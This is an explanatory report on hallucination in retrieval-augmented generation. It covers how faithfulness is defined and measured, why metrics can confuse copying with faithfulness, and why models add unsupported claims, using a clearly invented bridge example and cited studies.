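# Hallucination in answers composed from retrieved passages, and how far tuning can reduce it

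## How a model composes an answer from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds pieces of text relevant to a question, called the retrieved passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Web search, customer support and tools for querying a company's own documents all use RAG. Because the model words the answer itself, it can include claims that the passages don't support. In RAG, such a claim counts as a hallucination even if it is true. An answer is faithful if the passages support every claim in it. People who build these systems can change many settings, such as the number of passages and the randomness in the model's choice of words. This report examines how far those settings can reduce hallucination before the answer becomes a copy of its sources.

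### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name and describes a system that still illustrates the steps well. The system split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, and another did the same for each question. The system scored each chunk by the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), which training had made large for chunks likely to contain the answer. It then retrieved the highest-scoring chunks, five or ten of them during training. Lewis and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard formula that scores chunks by the words they share with the question. It beat their own retriever on a fact-checking task but did much worse on question answering.

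Next, the passages go into the model's input along with the question. Lewis and colleagues paired the question with one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages with higher search scores. Most later systems put the question and all the passages into a single prompt. In *Bandits in Prod* (2026), a study of tuning such systems while they run, the prompt consists of instructions, then the passages labeled "Context:", then the question labeled "Question:". Apart from such labels, the passages are ordinary input text.

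From this input the model produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question *x*, the passages *z* and the part of the answer that already exists. The probability of a whole answer *y* with *n* tokens is the product of those steps:

P(y | x, z) = P(y₁ | x, z) · P(y₂ | x, z, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, z, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

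Suppose a user asks when the Harrow Bridge opened, and the retrieved passage (invented for this example) reads "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of work." After generating "The Harrow Bridge opened in", the model might give 1932 a probability of 95% and 1931 a probability of 1%, with the rest spread over other tokens (treating a year as one token, for simplicity). Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here 1932. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one answer in a hundred would have 1931. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step and returns the one with the highest overall score. The new token joins the input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end token.

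Retrieved passages raise the probability of some tokens and lower that of others, and so does parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any passage. None of these probabilities measures whether the passages support a token. Lewis and colleagues observed both influences when their system wrote a quiz question about Hemingway from five passages. They tracked how much weight each passage had for each token. At the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the weight was concentrated on the passage that mentions the novel. After the title's first token, it spread over all five. The underlying language model, given no passages, completed "The Sun" to the same title.

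Parametric memory can help the user. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Some of these answers may have followed from clues in the passages, but others presumably came from memory alone. Those answers count as hallucinated by the strict standard, even though they are correct.

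### Copying and composing

Most earlier systems used an extractive reader instead of a generator. An extractive reader computes where the answer starts and ends in the passages and returns the words in between. The survey *Retrieving and Reading* (2021) points out that this design assumes the correct answer is somewhere in the text. The generator of Lewis and colleagues scored 11.8% on questions whose answers were not in the retrieved passages, where an extractive reader would score zero. Google's featured snippets, the website excerpts shown with some search results, are a familiar example of extractive answers.

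In an abstractive answer, the model uses its own words and can draw conclusions that no single source contains. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. An answer made of quotations needed four sentences about the films and the directors, and left the user to make the comparison. A freely worded answer began with "No" and identified one director as Argentine and the other as British.

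Rewording also lets an answer fit the question, but simplifying can add claims the sources don't support. Another of their users asked for an explanation of the Episcopal Church's hierarchy for a third-grader. The sources had phrases like "synodical governance", and the answer described a big team that makes decisions together. It also said the members make sure everyone agrees, which goes slightly beyond the "shared authority" in the source.

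A model can also combine information from several passages. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) raised the number of passages from 10 to 100, and accuracy improved by 6% on a set of trivia questions and by 3.5% on Natural Questions. Most extractive readers peaked at 10 to 20 passages. Izacard and Grave took this as evidence that generative models are good at combining information. The evidence is indirect, because a larger set of passages is also more likely to include the one that matters, though extractive readers had the same advantage and did not benefit from it. An answer may also draw on separate parts of one passage. In *CLAPNQ*, a benchmark by Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, the human-written answers often join non-adjacent sentences and are about a third as long as the passage.

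Generators are less useful when the answer is simply a phrase in the text. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) compared nine readers on such questions, and the extractive ones did better on average. Kedia, Zaidi and Lee (2022) wrote in *FiE* that generators had begun to outperform extractive readers by combining passages, but were larger and slower and often hallucinated.

### Five answers about one bridge

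Worledge and colleagues divide the range between copying and free composition by how much information an answer contains compared with its source. A paraphrase contains the same information. An entailed answer contains no more than the source, but it may leave out details or draw a conclusion from the source. They use "abstractive" only for answers that may contain more than the source. More commonly, the word covers any answer in the model's own words, whether or not it is faithful to the source.

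The Harrow Bridge passage allows an example of each case.

| Answer | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of work. | Copy |
| Work on the Harrow Bridge lasted four years; the bridge opened in 1932. | Faithful paraphrase |
| Work on the Harrow Bridge began around 1928. | Supported inference |
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. | Intrinsic hallucination: contradicts the passage |
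| The Harrow Bridge, a design by the architect Edith Marlow, opened in 1932. | Extrinsic hallucination: adds what the passage does not contain |

The third answer is faithful even though the year 1928 doesn't appear in the passage. Deriving the year takes one subtraction and the assumption that the bridge opened soon after the work ended, and the word "around" allows for error in that assumption. "Work began in March 1928" would claim more than the passage supports.

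The terms come from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used "intrinsic" for summaries that misrepresent material in the document and "extrinsic" for those that add material a reader could not infer from it. They said that paraphrases and inferences are not hallucinations. Their intrinsic class was a little wider than contradiction. It included a summary that called the politician Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty but did not confirm that he had held the office. Later writers tend to simplify the distinction. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) uses the example of a document that dates an earthquake to 2020. Changing the date to 2015 is intrinsic, and adding a flood that the document never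 mentions is extrinsic.

Work on retrieval-augmented generation adopted these terms, with the retrieved passages replacing the document, but usage has since split. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the model's training data and intrinsic hallucination relative to the input. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) follows these definitions and counts an answer as an intrinsic hallucination if the given text cannot answer the question. The invented architect could be classified differently under this scheme. The rest of this report uses the older definitions because they are easier to apply to answers from retrieved passages, as they require no knowledge of the training data. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, makes the same distinction with plainer labels, marking each claim in an answer as entailed,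 contradicted or baseless.

### Faithful and true

Factuality is agreement with the world, and an answer can be factual without being faithful, or the reverse. If Edith Marlow really did design the Harrow Bridge, the last answer in the table is true but still unfaithful, because nothing in the passage supports the name. If the passage contains a misprint and the bridge opened in 1931, the copied answer is faithful but false, and the intrinsic hallucination happens to be right. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" from that document is factually correct but has hallucinated. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "faithfulness hallucination" from "factuality hallucination".

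Under the strict standard, an addition that the passages don't support counts against an answer even if it is true. Yu and colleagues defend this standard with the case of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so the answer should come from the company's current documents, and anyone can check a faithful answer by reading them. Maynez and colleagues took the more lenient view that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual. In their own study, annotators checked one-sentence summaries that four systems wrote of 500 BBC articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of those additions were wrong. The strict standard does not depend on that proportion, which has probably shifted since.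 The models were small by present standards, and the one with the most pretraining already produced the largest share of true additions.

Faithfulness alone does not make an answer good. In a test by Rosenthal and colleagues, a search supplied the passages and people rated the answers on a four-point scale. A model trained to stay close to its passages scored 3.8 for faithfulness and 3.2 for how appropriate its answers seemed to the question. The human-written reference answers scored higher for appropriateness, at 3.5, but only 3.0 for faithfulness, because the search had not always found the passages they were based on. The sample was small, at 40 answerable questions, but the pattern makes sense, because when a search retrieves the wrong passages, an answer can reproduce them perfectly and still be useless.

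Even a word-for-word copy can mislead. Suppose the article on the Harrow Bridge continues, "That bridge collapsed in 1951, and the present one dates from 1954." A user who asks how old the bridge is and gets only the copied first sentence will be misled, even though the source fully supports that sentence. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) found at least one problem of this sort in 30% of 1,600 summaries by systems that only copy. In one summary, "More than 200 climbers have died" was followed directly by "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the top of Everest. Most cases were milder, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. About 5% of the summaries had errors that made them say something the source did not support.

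The wording of the question can also affect which sentence the system copies. Search Engine Journal reported a test by Sarah Presch of Dragon Metrics, who searched Google for a link between coffee and hypertension and then for "no link". Both searches brought up snippets from the same Mayo Clinic article, the first about caffeine causing spikes in blood pressure and the second about caffeine having no long-term effect.

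### The settings that people can change

A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose rather than one the model learns. Hyperparameters that can affect hallucination fall into three groups: decoding settings, retrieval and prompt settings, and training settings. They act at different points in the sequence from question to answer.

Decoding settings control how the model turns probabilities into text. One of them, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws each token. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025), a study of automatic tuning, tested temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

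Retrieval and prompt settings determine what the input contains. *Bandits in Prod* varied the length of the chunks, their overlap, the number retrieved and the minimum relevance score for including a chunk. It also compared a one-line prompt instruction with a fuller set of rules, with and without examples.

Izacard and Grave trained their model for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the model's weights.

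These choices interact, so tuning them one at a time can mislead. *IRAH* (2026), a paper on automatic search for good retrieval settings, stresses this interaction. Izacard and Grave found, for example, that a model trained with only 5 passages per question but given 100 at test time answered 37.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 46.5% for a model trained with 100. Training the weaker model for another 1,000 steps with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0%.

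## How hallucination and copying are measured

Tuning a system requires separate measures of hallucination and copying. The most trusted hallucination counts come from people who check each answer against its retrieved passages. This is slow and expensive, so experimenters often use automatic metrics, which differ considerably in what they count.

### Human marking

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of human judgments that researchers still use as a test set, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Its question-answering part has 989 everyday questions with three passages each. Six language models from 2023 answered the questions under instructions to use only the passages. Two annotators independently highlighted every span (stretch of text) in the answers that the passages contradicted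 or did not support. A third person reviewed cases where the two differed considerably.

One question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the passage, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30. A model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a conflict. Their other main category was baseless information, which roughly matches extrinsic hallucination. They followed the strict standard but used a separate tag for unsupported details that might be true.

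The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) counted 5,767 answers in the question-answering subset, and 29.6% of them had at least one hallucinated span. The rate was 4.4% for GPT-4, 8.1% for GPT-3.5, 32.4% for the largest Llama 2 model and 51.2% for the smallest, Llama-2-7B. These models are now old, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

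The RAGTruth annotators also missed many hallucinations. Yu and colleagues report that when others re-annotated 408 of the answers and summaries, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then reviewed the whole evaluation set, which also includes descriptions of businesses written from structured data, and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original labels showed. Many of the new spans were small errors, such as "100 passengers" where the source had 100 people, five of them crew. A language model chose which labels the researchers would re-examine, so the new count depends partly on its judgment. Still, the original hallucination rates are probably too low. The undercount may be worst for the strongest models, if their errors are subtler.

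### Entailment models

An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It takes the passages and one sentence of the answer, and scores how likely the passages are to support that sentence. Sentences that score below a threshold, often 0.5, count as hallucinated. A good entailment model would accept "Work on the Harrow Bridge began around 1928" and reject "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931".

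Researchers usually report how well such a model matches human labels as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences it accepts and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured 78% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, one of the best entailment models of its time, on sentences from the RAGTruth question-answering subset. The model accepted 25% of the unsupported sentences and rejected 19% of the supported ones.

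Errors of that size badly distort a hallucination rate. Suppose 10 sentences in 100 are unsupported. The model would catch seven or eight of them but would also flag about 17 of the 90 supported sentences, for a reported rate of 24%. Godbole and Jia found large overestimates on this subset, but underestimates elsewhere. For one system's dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo, another evaluator they tested, flagged 6.3% of the sentences, while people had marked 19.2%.

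Godbole and Jia calibrated the threshold using human labels for one system's answers, which reduced the average error in the estimated rates for the other five systems from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4.

Many entailment models also accept only a few hundred words at a time, so they must check a claim against one chunk of text at a time. If the claim combines distant passages, no single chunk may fully support it. When Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-MiniCheck check a set of Wikipedia claims this way, the share of claims it wrongly rejected rose from 16% to 36%. This is a problem when measuring abstractive answers, which often combine passages.

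### Language-model judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the passages and the answer and told to look for unsupported claims. In an early test by Niu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo caught 91% of the hallucinated answers in the question-answering subset, but the annotators had found hallucinations in only a third of the answers it flagged. Given what the re-annotations found, the annotators had probably missed hallucinations in some of the others.

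*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, which shows the judge examples before it assesses a new answer. The examples are answers that other models gave to the same question, with the hallucinations marked by people. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, adding the examples raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% on RAGTruth questions, and from 65.2% to 77.6% on FaithBench, a set of article summaries on which earlier detectors had disagreed.

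On FaithBench, FaithJudge still passed 74 of the 396 summaries in which most annotators had found a clearly unwanted hallucination, and it flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. It also needs human-marked answers to every question it covers, so it is suitable for comparing models or settings on a fixed set of questions but can't check a live system's answers to new ones.

The measured hallucination rate also depends on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them, o3-mini itself flagged 64 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94, so the rate ranged from 6% to 18%. The judges agreed much more on rankings: all three put Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models and differed only on which of the other two came first. Rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, but a comparison between two settings can be informative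 when the same judge scores both.

A judge may also rely on what it learned in training. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested GPT models with sources that contradicted what they had learned, and found that they often followed their training instead of the source. Such a judge would tend to accept an addition that is true but that the source doesn't support. The same study found that most specialized metrics gave a summary a higher score when phrases that merely assert its accuracy were added, though the judges were less affected.

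### Word overlap and copying

The metric that takes the least compute is the share of an answer's words that also occur in the passages. It requires no model and can be used to detect an invented name like Edith Marlow. But a wrong date barely lowers it, since five of the six words in "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931" are in the passage.

Word overlap is more useful as a measure of copying. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined two versions that later studies of abstractiveness use. Their procedure goes through the answer from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also appears in the source, marks that run as a copied fragment and continues after it. If the next word does not appear in the source, the procedure counts it as new and moves on. For an answer of n words with k copied fragments, whose lengths are f₁ to fₖ:

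coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / n

density = (f₁² + f₂² + … + fₖ²) / n

Coverage is the share of words that belong to a copied fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. Each fragment therefore adds the square of its length to the total being averaged, so one long fragment raises density more than several short ones with the same total length. This lets density distinguish an answer that copies whole phrases from one that rearranges the same words.

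A third measure is the share of new n-grams in the answer. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and it is new if it does not occur in the passages. Studies often use bigrams, which are runs of two words.

The table shows all three measures for two of the earlier answers, with capitals and punctuation ignored. The passage is "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of work."

| Answer | Copied fragments | Coverage | Density | New bigrams |
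|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the Harrow Bridge lasted four years; the bridge opened in 1932. | work / the Harrow Bridge / four years / the / bridge opened in 1932 | 11/13 = 0.85 | (1 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 16)/13 = 2.38 | 6/12 = 50% |
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. | The Harrow Bridge opened in | 5/6 = 0.83 | 25/6 = 4.17 | 1/5 = 20% |

The two answers have almost the same coverage, although only the first is faithful to the passage. The second, false answer is closer to the source by density and by new bigrams. Density also depends on length. A complete copy of the passage has a density of 11 because it has 11 words, so densities are only fairly compared between answers of similar length.

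### How far the metrics agree

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of metric on dialogue and question answering. It calculated how well each metric matched existing hallucination labels on five sets of responses. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Metric | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
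| Entailment classifier trained on dialogue (Critic) | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.83 |
| Generated questions plus entailment (Q²) | 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| Similarity of word vectors to the source (K-BertScore) | 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.83 |
| General text evaluator (UniEval consistency) | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Combination of all five | 0.72 | 0.42 to 0.96 |

The first two metrics give yes-or-no verdicts and have a different scoring formula from the rest, so small gaps between rows mean little. The ranges are more informative, and they show that every metric except the judge did no better than guessing, or barely better, on at least one of the five sets. The dialogue classifier did well on the three sets from the benchmark closest to its training data and poorly on the other two.

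The metrics also correlated weakly with one another. On two of the sets, UniEval and K-BertScore agreed simply because both labeled every response a hallucination, which looked accurate because most of the responses were hallucinations. The choice of metric can change the result of an experiment. On one dialogue dataset, model size had a significant effect on hallucination when measured with the judge, but not when measured with the dialogue classifier.

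### When copying looks like faithfulness

The most serious problem for tuning is that many hallucination metrics partly measure copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) showed this in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, using human ratings of 16 summarization systems. Two entailment metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 with the human ratings of faithfulness, but at 0.59 and 0.76 with density, a measure of copying.

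Density alone ranked 81% of system pairs correctly, about as many as DAE. Among systems that were both faithful and abstractive, density varied little and ranked only 40% of pairs correctly, while DAE ranked 38% correctly. Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric so that it could not use density. It ranked 85% of all pairs correctly and 59% of pairs among the faithful, abstractive systems, so metrics can become less dependent on overlap, though 59% is still not good.

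Newer evaluators have the same weakness. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their bigrams that appeared in the source. In summaries and long answers, the five evaluators they studied, including GPT-4 Turbo, detected only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also wrongly rejected more of the supported claims when the overlap was low. The missed claims are partly due to difficulty, since anyone can easily miss one wrong word in a copied sentence.

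Metrics that compare meanings through vectors have a similar problem. Shen tested one on RAGTruth and found that GPT-4's hallucinated answers scored higher on average than its faithful ones. An answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard included a step the passages did not support, but it got a perfect score because its wording was so close to theirs.

An evaluator that wrongly flags paraphrased claims more often than copied ones can make hallucination appear to fall when the model is only copying more. Suppose a system's answers contain 100 claims, all of them supported, and the evaluator wrongly flags 20% of paraphrased claims and 5% of copied ones. If 80 of the claims are paraphrased and 20 are copied, it flags 17. If someone then changes a setting so that the model paraphrases 20 claims and copies 80, it flags 8. Measured hallucination falls by about half, although neither version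 hallucinated.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because the passages normally support what a model copies from them, so more copying can also reduce actual hallucination. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can report density with the hallucination rate, or have people check a sample of answers from both versions. A fall in the measured rate is much more convincing if density stayed about the same.

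### Answers, claims and trap questions

Two studies can use the same metric and still report very different rates because they use different denominators. A rate per answer is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, as in the RAGTruth figures above. A rate per claim is the share of all claims that are unsupported. Some studies instead use trap questions, whose answers are missing from the passages, and report how often the model answers instead of declining.

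A hypothetical system receives 100 questions, ten of which are traps. It declines six of the traps and answers the other four, with one unsupported claim in each answer. It also makes one unsupported claim in eight of its 90 ordinary answers. If every answer has five claims, 12 of the 470 claims are unsupported, or 2.6%. Unsupported claims appear in 12% of all 100 responses, including the six refusals, and in 40% of the responses to trap questions.

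No fixed factor converts between the hallucination rates per claim, per answer and per trap question. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an answer with five claims has a 10% chance. A setting that only shortened answers from ten claims to five would therefore cut the rate per answer by almost half without changing the rate per claim. In the data that Godbole and Jia analyzed, people had marked 19.2% of one system's sentences as unsupported, and 49.0% of its summaries contained at least one such sentence. The rate per trap question depends on how tempting the traps are, and it doesn't measure errors in ordinary answers.

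The choice of material can change the result even when the unit is the same. FaithJudge flagged 25% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of the FaithBench articles, but 9% of its summaries of news articles from RAGTruth. Some experimenters generate documents whose contents they know in advance, so that software can score the answers without judges or human marking.

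## Why a model adds what the passages do not say

Some hallucinations happen by chance, as when sampling draws a year that had a 1% probability. In other cases, the unsupported word was likely to be sampled, and researchers have studied four causes of this: passages that lack the answer, parametric memory that contradicts the passage, training on answers that go beyond their sources, and mistakes earlier in the same answer.

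### Passages that lack the answer

The highest-scoring passages do not always answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about what a 404 error means and how a typing mistake can cause one is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. A faithful response would be that the passage doesn't contain the answer, but the question makes the name of a laboratory a likely continuation.

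In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models answer a question even when the retrieved passages are insufficient. They call passages sufficient if a plausible answer follows from them. People used this definition to judge the passages for 115 deliberately difficult questions, and five models then answered the questions.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages | Correct, insufficient passages |
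|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

All five models made more errors when the passages were insufficient, though the difference was small for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only about 52 questions had insufficient passages, so a single answer changes a rate by about two percentage points, and the models date from 2024. Joren and colleagues count only wrong answers as hallucinations. The strict standard also counts the correct answers in the last column, which raises the rates for insufficient passages to between 27% and 50%.

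Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Others combined the passages with memory. In the larger question sets that Joren and colleagues also examined, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model had to supply the role from memory.

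Irrelevant or incomplete passages may be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second figure covers only the questions for which the passages fell short, and those may be harder. Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining 100% of questions to 18.6%, while GPT-4o went only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the passages do answer many of the questions, but Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context makes a model more confident.

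*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes one remedy, a Google system that breaks a complex question into parts and searches repeatedly for sufficient passages before it answers.

### Memory that contradicts the passage

Even when the right passage is in the prompt, what the model learned in training (its parametric memory) can favor a different token. Suppose many web pages in the training data gave 1931 as the year the Harrow Bridge opened, but the passage gives 1932. The model might still assign 1931 a probability of 60% and 1932 only 35%.

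Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, collected real conflicts of this kind from six sets of questions. They had a model answer each question several times without a passage, and kept the questions for which at least half of its answers agreed. From these they selected the cases where GPT-4o and a second model both confirmed that the remembered answer contradicted an accurate passage. With the passage in the prompt, Llama 3 8B still gave the remembered answer to between 7% and 14% of the questions, depending on the set, and the passage's answer to between 53% and 78%. The remaining answers matched neither.

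The same model gave its remembered answer much more often on ConFiQA, a benchmark whose passages contain deliberate falsehoods. On the benchmark's simplest questions, it gave the remembered answer 38.5% of the time and the passage's answer 26.2% of the time. The difference between the two tests probably comes from how firmly training had established the facts. The remembered answers in the first test were all wrong, while many of those in ConFiQA were presumably true and common in the training data.

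A false passage can also override a model's memory, so memory does not prevail by default. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) gave models passages with false answers and warned them that the passages might be misleading. A decoding method that can shift weight back to memory raised accuracy by up to 65.4 percentage points. Where the gain was largest, the unmodified model must have answered no more than about a third of the questions correctly.

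### Training on answers that add

Models learn to write answers partly from examples, called references. For each reference answer y to a question x with passages z, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x, z) + log P(y₂ | x, z, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, z, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the reference, whether or not the passage supports it. Suppose that 30% of the references about bridges name an architect whom the passage does not mention, and that nothing in the input indicates which references do so. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so the model learns to begin a phrase about the architect 30% of the time. The name that follows can only come from memory or from a plausible guess.

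Real training data can be much noisier than that. The 500 BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues studied come from XSum, a dataset that uses the opening sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the document. The opening sentence often has details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, such as a person's first name. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of these references, and the models trained on them hallucinated about as often. This suggests that the models may have learned to hallucinate from the references, but small models also hallucinate for other reasons.

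Joren and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning (training further) a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions with their standard answers, whether or not the passages contained enough information to answer them. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model declined to answer 11.8% of questions before fine-tuning and none afterwards. Its correct answers rose from 28.8% to 31.4%, but its wrong answers rose more, from 59.4% to 68.6%. On a second set, HotPotQA, the model also stopped declining, but it gave fewer correct answers than before.

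Joren and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", but the model still declined at most about 2% of questions, even when all the replacements were for questions with insufficient passages. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because they chose between versions of each fine-tuned model by the share of correct answers, which favors versions that always attempt an answer.

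### Early mistakes that shape the rest

Each token depends on the ones before it, including the wrong ones, so one error can make another likely. Suppose sampling draws 1931, an improbable and incorrect year, for the Harrow Bridge, and the answer continues "after work that began in". Because the passage mentions four years of work, the most probable year is now 1927, which is also wrong.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number is prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a series of flights connects two cities. With greedy decoding, GPT-4 and ChatGPT began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no". Finding the right answer takes several steps, which a model generally cannot complete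 in the computation for one token, so the opening word was often wrong. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9%.

The models then wrote explanations that fit their wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. To find out whether such claims came from missing knowledge, Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about each claim in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

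The flight questions are the closest to retrieval-augmented generation, because the prompt lists every available flight. In one answer GPT-4 included a flight from City K to City G that was not on the list. When it was asked about that flight separately, with the same list in the prompt, it correctly answered that there was no such flight.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions that would provoke snowballing, so their error rates do not apply to ordinary questions. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated the errors on senators and reduced the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained snowballed claims, because a mistake in the reasoning can have the same effect as a wrong opening word.

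*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in answers by Llama models. Its method traces each generated token back through the network to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it. Hallucinated fragments drew more on the model's own earlier text and less on the passages. Hu and colleagues think a model hallucinates when it produces a content word the way it would produce a linking word, which depends mostly on what comes just before it in the sentence. The pattern fits snowballing, but it could also arise when the passages contain nothing the model can use.

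### Evidence from inside models

If memory competes with the passages, the competition should be visible inside the network. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, which add information to a running vector. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the passages. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, and research has linked them to facts learned in training. Researchers can therefore roughly separate the contribution of memory from that of the input.

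Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied Llama-2-7B using answers from RAGTruth. For each attention head, they took the 10% of passage tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar their vectors were to that of the generated token. For each feed-forward layer, they measured how much it changed the token probabilities read off the running vector. Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher similarity scores in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers made larger changes in hallucinated answers. Heads that copy tokens from the input tended to show the strongest link with hallucination.

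These are correlations, so Sun and colleagues also intervened. They scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, amplified five of the later feed-forward layers tenfold. Each change lowered the probability of existing faithful answers more than the same change to neighboring heads or layers did. This shows that the components matter for faithful answers, although such drastic changes don't happen in normal use.

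In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases, GPT-4o judged that the copying heads had attended to the relevant part of the passage, so the information must have been lost later in the network. Sun and colleagues then built a correction that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers whenever their scores suggest that the next token is a hallucination. GPT-4o compared answers in pairs and found some reduction in hallucination with the correction.

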